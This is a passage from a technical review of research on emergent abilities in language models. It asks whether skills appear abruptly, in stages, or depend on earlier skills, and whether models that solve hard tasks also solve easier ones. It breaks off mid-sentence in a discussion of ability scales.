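Another way to look for a jump is to compare models by how well they predict text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability a model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, regardless of model size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were two collections of exam questions (MMLU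 and C-Eval) and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

To see whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability of the correct option. This measure also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but before that point it was no better than the score for giving all four options equal probability. For the exams, this is a good answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, where exact-match scoring could matter more because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

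After the threshold, scores climbed gradually. This suggests that improvement begins at a particular point, but gives little evidence of a sudden jump to a new level. If performance depends mainly on the loss, the loss alone could also make skills appear in a particular order, even if none were a prerequisite for another.

### Breakthroughs inside a smooth average

An average over many skills can hide sudden changes in each of them. If a model learns a thousand skills, each in one quick step at a different time, its average loss falls in a thousand tiny steps and looks smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such steps by dividing the loss in two ways. They followed the loss on individual tokens, and they divided each change according to the direction in which the parameters had moved:

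$$\text{change due to a direction} \approx \text{slope of the loss in that direction} \times \text{distance moved}$$

A method called POLCA adds a correction for the curvature of the loss. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and groups tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction. The tokens in a group might share a skill that nobody specified beforehand.

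POLCA was first tested on a 9-million-parameter network learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1, and no group had more than about 51% carries. With POLCA, the best group had 97%. POLCA searches many directions, which gives it more chances to find a good group by luck, but one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries.

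They also reported that 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. However, they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The percentage therefore shows that learning continued after the average loss levelled off, but the evidence that it was sudden comes from the shapes of the curves.

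Using POLCA on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, researchers found groups such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They refined the labels by hand and acknowledge that the method needs very frequent checkpoints, which would be expensive for large models. If the results hold up, they support the view that individual skills develop in sudden steps. Because these steps happen at different times, the model as a whole could still develop without stages.

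### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages of the whole network. They measured how much the parameters can vary around their current values without making the loss much worse. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most *ε* above the current one. As *ε* shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

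$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where *λ* is the local learning coefficient. With one parameter *w* and a loss of *w*², the settings within *ε* = 0.0001 of the minimum span a width of 0.02, and *λ* is 1/2. With a loss of *w*⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, they span 0.2, and *λ* is 1/4. A lower coefficient thus means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well.

The researchers estimated *λ* throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then checked what had changed in each of the five resulting stages.

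| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use the position of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token took shape |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

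An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so the model can continue a repeated passage. It relies on the previous-token heads. The first two stages also match the progression from short to longer word sequences that Michaelov and colleagues found in much larger models.

Of these results, this one comes closest to a developmental sequence for a whole network, because the stage boundaries came from a measure that does not refer to any particular skill. The boundaries are not very clean, though, since the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions with other random seeds, but they do not claim that the stages are universal or that changes in geometry cause the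 changes in behaviour. They expect the transitions to be more gradual in larger models.

### Watching one skill appear

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of abrupt change. It covers Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. In one task, the prompt gave a sequence ending in 9, then repeated it up to 8, and the model had to supply the 9. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the change took no more than about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Probability is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing pass mark cannot have produced the jump.

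At the same time, attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant tokens. To test whether this mattered, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. The earlier model then recovered most of the later model's performance. This is good causal evidence that the earlier model had performed worse because it did not attend to the relevant tokens. It does not show that the earlier model had a latent ability, because that model could not yet produce the copied patterns by itself.

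The researchers tested each task with a single prompt and chose the heads by their effect on that prompt. They say they used only one because adding prompts slightly changes the time of emergence. A skill that looks sudden on one prompt could spread more slowly across many prompts.

The timing also varied from run to run. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, but some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it. In a separate experiment, a one-layer transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each determined by three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly as the network learned each bit. Learning was abrupt even though no output bit depended on another and the order in which the network learned them varied between seeds.

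### Success and failure at the same size

Random variation between training runs also complicates the dispute over model size, because most published curves use only one run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one mostly failing and the other doing well. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

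Suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs rises from 40% at one model size to 60% at the next. The average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher with one run at each size could see a jump, no change or a collapse, depending on the random seeds.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They did find one abrupt change with size, which was that successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the experiment on width. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so training one model per size could badly overstate how large a model has to be to succeed.

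Because training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, researchers took a finished Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer, and retrained it 80 times on news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, some runs scored near 0% and others 25% or more. Random guessing among the answer choices scores 25%, so the split mostly separates runs that learned to give a valid answer from those that didn't, and is much weaker evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge. With the same mixture, all runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

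Their grammar experiment is a better example of a qualitative difference. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a shortcut based on word order. On new sentences where the two gave different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut. The random seed affected which of these two ways of doing the task a network learned. A run that learns the shortcut may never reach the stage that the others reach, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which every model passes through the same stages.

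### Score, mechanism and usefulness

A score, the mechanism behind it and the usefulness of the result can change abruptly at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour and internal structure need not change together or equally suddenly. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, parts of a mechanism were forming before its behaviour changed. In the exact-match example, steady improvement in the same mechanism is enough to make the score jump.

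How useful an answer is depends on what someone needs it for. For a person copying a ten-digit account number, one wrong digit ruins the result, so a rise from 35% to 90% fully correct answers is a real and possibly sudden gain. Someone who will edit a rough translation anyway benefits a little from each extra word the model gets right. Exact match is therefore a reasonable measure of usefulness for some tasks, but a poor guide to how a skill develops. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds like the one for account numbers.

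The staged view requires a change in mechanism, such as a network that stops relying on common word sequences and starts finding repeated sequences in the text and continuing them. A jump in score or usefulness is neither necessary nor sufficient. The change must also recur in the same order across training runs and affect enough of the network's behaviour to mark a period in its development. Baherwani and colleagues have strong evidence that a few narrow skills change abruptly, but the timing varies between runs. Hoogland and colleagues come closer to showing stages in the development of a whole model, but their language model had only two layers.

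## Does learning one skill depend on having learned another?

Different models could learn skills in the same order because some skills are more common in the training text, because the training algorithm picks up some patterns more easily, or because models build later skills out of earlier ones. The earlier skill is a prerequisite only in the last case. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart just from when each skill emerges, but they can by running experiments that change the training.

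### Common skills first

According to Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta improve predictions far more often than others, so a well-trained network should learn the most useful ones first. Michaud and colleagues assume that usefulness follows a power law. If we number the quanta from most to least used, the *k*-th one helps on a share of the text given by

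$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. Once a network has learned the first *n*, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the later ones:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The avoidable loss therefore follows a power law too. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the exponent *α* was about 0.083. With that value, a model would have to learn more than 4,000 times as many quanta to halve its avoidable loss.

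If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it helps, the *k*-th takes *k*^(α+1) times as long as the first. With *α* = 0.4, the tenth takes 25 times as long and the hundredth about 630 times.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. Each input had 100 random bits and a signal showing which subtask applied, and the network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent, and the error on each fell suddenly. Because the researchers had picked the bits for each subtask at random, learning one subtask gave no information about the others. So frequency alone can produce both an order and abrupt learning.

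Language fits the quantization model less well. On most tokens, loss fell at several model sizes rather than in a single jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to those tokens. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the quantization model hard to refute.

### Strong patterns first

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Networks trained this way often learn simple solutions before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias.

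Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out mathematically how deep linear networks learn. These networks have several layers, but each layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs, so the whole network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. The researchers split the input-output relationship in the training data into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. In data about living things, the features that distinguish animals from plants might form a strong pattern, and those that distinguish robins from canaries a weak one.

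Take one pattern and two layers with a single weight each, *a* and *b*. The network has learned the pattern when *ab* = *s*. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

where *τ* sets the speed of learning. The rate of change of each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If both start close to zero, neither moves much at first, even though the error is large. If they start equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows

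$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

This is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a fast rise and a levelling off at *s*. The time it takes to go from a small starting value *ε* to within *ε* of *s* is approximately

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so a pattern that is twice as strong takes a little over half as long to learn. A network with one layer follows *τ* d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u* instead, and its learning time is about *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*), without the division by *s*. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) traces the strong ordering in deep networks to that missing factor. With *τ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.001, the times are:

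| Strength of the pattern | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Adding a layer makes the network learn patterns in a clear sequence with abrupt transitions, rather than nearly all at once, but learning one pattern doesn't help it learn another. Under the starting conditions that Saxe and colleagues used for their solution, the patterns don't interact, so deleting the strongest one from the data wouldn't change when the network learns the others. Simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the solution. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, although the researchers warn that this probably depends on the task. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports that later experiments extended the result to deep nonlinear networks.

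The point where *a* and *b* are both zero is a saddle, where the loss is flat but can still decrease in some direction. A network learning many patterns can pass close to one saddle after another, with the loss levelling off near each and dropping in between. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to several kinds of network, including those based on attention. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, such as neurons or attention heads. Linear networks learn solutions of increasing rank, adding one pattern at a time.

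The data alone do not determine the number of steps, though. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes two forms of a simplified attention layer. One learns the components of its input one at a time, strongest first, and the other learns them all at once, in a single sharp drop in loss. If changing the layer's design can merge the steps into one, separate steps are weak evidence that learning the later components depends on having learned the earlier ones.

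Animals may learn in a similar way. In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) compare mice with networks and point out that a learner can appear to try one strategy after another without deliberately testing any of them. In the networks, the apparent strategies are saddle points where learning slows.

Frequency and simplicity are hard to separate in practice. A pattern's strength is a total over the whole training set, so more frequent patterns are also stronger.

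### Waiting without depending

A skill can start to improve just as another is completed even when the two are unrelated, so this timing alone doesn't establish a prerequisite. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated odd-or-even problems, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task improved rapidly only after the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times, so frequency alone doesn't explain the timing.

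Their explanation is that the tasks compete for updates to the same parameters. If a training method moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the data only to choose the direction, the common task determines nearly every direction until it is almost learned, because it has the larger effect on nearly every parameter. The rarer task makes progress once the error on the common one has almost gone. Under plain gradient descent, the effects of the two tasks add up, and in a simplified model the rarer task's learning time grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. Adam, a popular training method, gave results in between.

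If competition is the cause, removing the common task should make the rarer one arrive sooner. A prerequisite would have the opposite effect.

### Skills made of other skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They define a model's competence on a skill as the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills as the same share on texts that need both.

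They start from the observation that making a model and its training set ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss, and they don't model training itself. They then join the texts in pairs. Each joined text has twice as many chances of an error, but the larger model makes half as many errors, so the two effects cancel. The larger model is therefore guaranteed to do as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one was guaranteed to do on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

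These results are minimum guarantees, so they don't show that models learn single skills first and combinations later. A model could become good at pairs much earlier than the guarantees require. The theory also contains no dependencies between basic skills. Its most useful contribution here is a counting argument. With 10,000 basic skills there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, far more than any training set could cover, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be able to use combinations it never saw.

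*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in levels and requires prerequisites for every level above the lowest. It shows what would follow if skills depended on one another, but it can't be evidence that they do, because prerequisites are one of its assumptions.

At a more basic level, success on a composite task also depends on how reliable each component skill is. Suppose a task needs three skills, each works independently with probability 0.5, and the task fails if any of them fails. The model succeeds with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. If each skill improves to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.51. Exact-match scores jump for the same reason, with tokens in place of skills.

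Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied such products in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They trained a model on pictures of a large red circle and of objects that differed from it in one property (shape, colour or size). After about 20 passes through the data, the model could draw objects that differed in two properties, but it needed about 40 to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in all three. The model was slow to learn colour, which delayed the whole combination. The score multiplied the probabilities of the right shape, colour and size, so it had to stay low until all three were right.

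Okawa and colleagues add a simple formula. If a model has a chance *p* of acquiring each basic skill at each step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all *n* skills by step *t* is

$$P_n(t) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If each skill has a probability *p* = 0.05 of being learned at each step, the chance of having learned every skill a task needs passes one half at step 14 for one skill, step 31 for three and step 53 for ten. Tasks that need more skills come later even though the skills are independent and arrive in random order. Frequency in the training data can override this pattern. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, one combination absent from the training set emerged before the combinations in it, which the researchers attribute to the unequal numbers of men and women in the photographs.

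### What removing a skill should do

The explanations predict different results when a researcher retrains a model without the earlier skill:

| Why the earlier skill comes first | What happens to the later skill without it |
|---|---|
| It is more common or a stronger pattern | It arrives at the same time |
| It competes for the same updates | It arrives sooner |
| It helps but is not necessary | It arrives later |
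| It is a prerequisite | It never arrives |

Delaying the earlier skill is a milder test. If a model normally learns plurals at 20 billion tokens and the researcher postpones them to 100 billion, a skill that depends on plurals should be delayed too.

Removing training examples is much easier than removing a skill. A model may learn plurals from ordinary sentences even if the researcher deletes every exercise about them, so the researcher has to check that the skill is missing. The researcher must also replace the deleted text, and the replacement could help or hinder the later skill.

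Okawa and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment, varying the number of pictures that showed a given property from none to 300. The model learned to change colour after about 10 pictures of a large blue circle, but it learned to change shape only after a higher threshold of large red triangles. It needed more pictures for unseen combinations than for those in the training set. This is good evidence that the parts matter in their task, where they controlled everything the model saw. They caution against applying their findings directly to large models.

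### Training with and without the earlier skill

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) ran comparisons of this kind on language models in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They call skill A a prerequisite of skill B, and draw an arrow from A to B, if a model trained on an equal mixture of the two needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone.

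One test used chains of variables. Given "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", the model has to work out that y is 0 and b is 1. The researchers trained a pretrained model with 125 million parameters either on questions about the third variable alone or on an equal mixture of questions about the first three. With the mixture, the model reached the same loss on the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps. Only a third of the mixture concerned that variable, so the model needed about a fifth as many questions about it.

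The easier questions clearly helped, but the model trained without them also reached the target, so separate practice on the earlier skills was unnecessary. The skills themselves may still have been necessary, because a model that learns to find b may well learn to find y along the way.

The pattern was similar for realistic tasks. Training on a mixture of question writing and question answering in English and Spanish gave 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions than training on that task alone, even though the mixture had only a quarter as many examples of it. Chen, Roberts and colleagues also built a method that keeps shifting the mixture towards skills the model hasn't learned yet and skills that help with those. On the variable chains, this method gave about 36 percentage points higher accuracy than random sampling for the same amount of training. That is a large improvement for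 a developer with a fixed budget, but it is an improvement in how quickly the model learns.

Some of the arrows cannot be prerequisites in the ordinary sense. In three-digit addition, practising the tens digit let the model learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. The arrows also depend heavily on how the researchers divide up the data. A collection of instructions split by type had 97.4% of the possible arrows, while a collection of legal texts split by source had only 3.9%. In the instruction data, most pairs of skills therefore had arrows in both directions. Two skills can help each other, but if each strictly required the other, neither could be learned first.

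### Suppressing a grammatical mechanism

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) interfered with a mechanism inside BERT rather than with its training examples. BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Early in training, some of its attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's score on the BLiMP grammar test starts to rise.

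To see whether the grammar scores depended on this attention pattern, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
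| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The average BLiMP score is too high to support the conclusion of Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. Guessing gives 0.50, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over chance. The researchers themselves say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words in general, which could explain part of the drop in grammar scores. Because the penalty was applied throughout training, the experiment can't show whether the model needed the pattern to learn grammar or only to apply it.

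The brief delay gave slightly better results at 100,000 steps, though the advantage faded with longer training. Under longer suppression, the model began to improve by another strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty after that change, the usual attention pattern never appeared suddenly. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the change. The two strategies seem to compete, so how a model learns grammar can depend on what it learns first, even though there is more than one way to learn it.

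This remains some of the better evidence for dependency in a language model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect weaken. Comparing finished models would not have revealed the dependency, since models with more of the attention pattern did not score better across random seeds. But the supposed prerequisite is a mechanism rather than a skill, so the result provides little evidence about whether one skill requires another.

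### Reaching the answer without the parts

If a composite skill strictly depends on its parts, a model that performs it should use them. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models questions that take two steps, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. They looked for the intermediate step inside the network with the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into words as if that layer were the last.

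When a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Even similar-looking tasks could differ. Adding 10 and doubling left different traces from adding 100 and doubling. About 82% of examples had either a very weak or a fairly strong trace of the intermediate step, and the strength of the trace did little to predict the model's accuracy on a task.

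The geometry of the network's word representations predicted the route much better. The model tended to answer directly when the same shift in that space led from most inputs to their final answers. The correlation across tasks was r² = 0.65, and results were similar for the other models.

Getting each step right on its own also did not guarantee that a model could answer the combined question. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed in this way. For Llama 3, the failure rate fell from 72% with 1 billion parameters to 39% with 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering, failed less often, with o4-mini failing 18% of the time. In the product formula, a model that can do every step always succeeds, so the formula leaves out the ability to combine steps.

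Direct answers suggest that a model need not work through the parts every time it performs a composite task. The logit lens could miss an intermediate step stored in another form, but a second decoding method and direct changes to the network's activity supported the same conclusion. It is harder to say whether the model needed the parts to learn the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined only questions for which the model could also do each step separately, so every direct answer they found came from a model that already had the supposed prerequisites.

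## Can a model that solves harder tasks also solve the easier ones?

If stages are cumulative, a finished model that passes a later task should also pass the earlier ones. Researchers can test this without training checkpoints, but they have to know which task comes first. Gemma multiplied long numbers but could not compare fractions, and phi-2 did the reverse. Neither clearly failed the easier task, because it is unclear which task is easier. A failure is easier to interpret when solving one task is part of solving the other.

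### Matched easy and hard questions

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 732 pairs of easy and hard questions from school mathematics, programming and instruction-following. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of existing questions, and human annotators chose and corrected the drafts. The hard version had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one pair, John has 2 houses with 3 bedrooms each. The easy question is how many bedrooms there are (6). In the hard version, each bedroom also has 2 windows, and the question is how many windows there are (12).

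The consistency score is the share of solved hard questions whose easy version the model also solves. If a model solves 60 hard questions and the easy versions of 54 of them, its score is 54/60, or 90%. Because sampled answers vary, Yang and colleagues use probabilities:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

Here *P*(*a*ᵢ) is the chance that one sampled answer to the easy question in pair *i* is right, and *P*(*b*ᵢ) is the same for the hard question. Take two invented models and two pairs:

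| Model | Pair 1, easy | Pair 1, hard | Pair 2, easy | Pair 2, hard | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.72 + 0.10) / 1.0 = 82% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.40 + 0.18) / 1.0 = 58% |

Both models average 70% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. B scores lower than A because, on the first pair, it does worse on the easy version than on the hard one. A does better on the easy version of every pair, as a cumulative order predicts, but its occasional errors still lower its score to 82%. So a score below 100% is not by itself evidence against the order.

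GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average in the study, at 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B had the lowest, at 51.0%. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5% of all the easy questions and 88.1% of those whose harder version it had solved, a difference of less than three points. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 34.5% and 74.7%, a difference of 40 points. A model that lacks a skill should fail both versions of a question, which seems to be what happened with Llama 2, while most of GPT-4 Turbo's few failures on easy questions look more like slips.

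Yang and colleagues' case studies fit this reading. They examined pairs of math problems in which GPT-4 was more likely to solve the hard version than the easy one. In one pair, the easy problem included unnecessary information, and GPT-4 reached the right answer but then carried out an extra step. In others, it misread the question or started counting at day 1 instead of day 0. These errors don't suggest that GPT-4 had skipped an earlier stage of arithmetic.

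The study has no human baseline. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100% in theory, ignoring carelessness, but people also make careless mistakes. The easy questions came from public collections, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise the scores.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text-editing tasks. They ordered the questions of each kind by how hard people expect them to be, using a measure that matched those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then converted each measure to the percentage of people expected to fail.

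The models succeeded less often on questions that were harder for humans, and the correlations were high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But the models also made errors on the easiest questions, a pattern that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues call difficulty discordance. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty level of any test, after adjusting for guessing in science. The clearest exception was GPT-4 in science, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

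Some of these "easy" questions were not very easy. One asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto and has an expected human failure rate of 92%. The scores also average over 15 wordings of each prompt. Models without instruction tuning could answer some easy questions only when the prompt was carefully worded, so part of the discordance is a failure of elicitation. The study shows that human difficulty predicts a model's average success well but does not reliably predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

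### What later models do

Both studies are now dated, since they used models from 2024 or earlier and left out reasoning models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of the same failures in OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often the failures occur.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested reasoning models more systematically. Its problems include well-known puzzles rewritten so that the answer is trivial. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if everyone fits into the boat. The models consistently failed on easy problems, including these puzzles, even when they could solve differently described problems that required the same logic. The familiar wording probably led them to give the original puzzle's solution. If so, a model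 can solve a famous puzzle partly from memory, and its success is poor evidence that it has the simpler skills a person would use.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models on puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves and begins by solving the puzzle for *n* − 1 disks, so the larger task contains the smaller one. Models sometimes made their first wrong move earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt supplied the solution method, so at least some of the difficulty was in carrying out a known procedure for many steps.

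Reasoning models up to mid-2025 thus still failed some tasks that were easier than ones they solved. Much stronger models have appeared since, and we can't tell from these results how often they fail this way.

### Tests of core knowledge

Child development provides an order that does not depend on how hard adults find a question. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, used it to test 230 models that take images or video as well as text. They wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions on 12 abilities and arranged the abilities by the stages of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. The earliest stage includes permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists. Perspective-taking, or working out what someone else can see, comes in a later one, and understanding intentions and using tools come in the last. These are some of the results,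 as percentages:

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Earliest | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Perspective-taking | Later | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| Understanding intentions | Last | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| Tool use | Last | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

Li and colleagues found that, across all the models, performance was significantly better on later abilities than on earlier ones. Of four abilities, GPT-4o and o1 match or beat people on the two from the last stage and do far worse on the other two. Larger models improved less on seven of the nine earlier-stage abilities than on the last-stage ones, and they did worse than smaller models on perspective-taking. Reasoning models did not differ significantly from ordinary ones on 10 of the 12 abilities.

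The researchers rotated the answer options so that favoring option A would not raise a model's score, and they tried 11 prompts. Most prompts made no difference, but one that described the relevant concept raised accuracy by more than 6%, so default prompting understated what the models could do.

They also paired 45 questions with altered versions that kept the wording but changed the picture so that the opposite answer was correct. A model that understands the concept should get both right, while one that relies on a familiar pattern should get only the original right. Most models beat chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on both. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions. This is good evidence that the ordinary scores overstate understanding, but 45 pairs across 12 abilities are too few to compare the abilities.

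It is less clear whether the results break a human developmental order. Li and colleagues put understanding intentions in Piaget's last stage, but they also cite research showing that infants have a rudimentary knowledge of actions and social relations. Their questions can also be harder than the infant tests that inspired them. In one permanence task, a ball goes under a cup, the cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model could register that the ball still exists but lose track of which cup it is under. The human scores don't settle this, because they came from 20 online workers, not from children.

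QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model, has nearly the opposite profile to GPT-4o on two of the abilities in the table. Of the 30 models whose scores the paper lists, seven do fairly well on perspective-taking but score below 35% on intentions. Their profiles are so similar that the cause may be a difference in how the researchers tested them. If the scores are right, "later abilities first" is not a general rule for models either.

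### Order within one ability

Even if there is no order across abilities, a model that solves the harder questions within one ability might also solve the easier ones. To look for this kind of order, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions. Each rubric covers one ability, area of knowledge or other source of difficulty, such as length, and starts at level 0 for no demand. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve a question at level *l*, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

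The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success against the level of demand. To this they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

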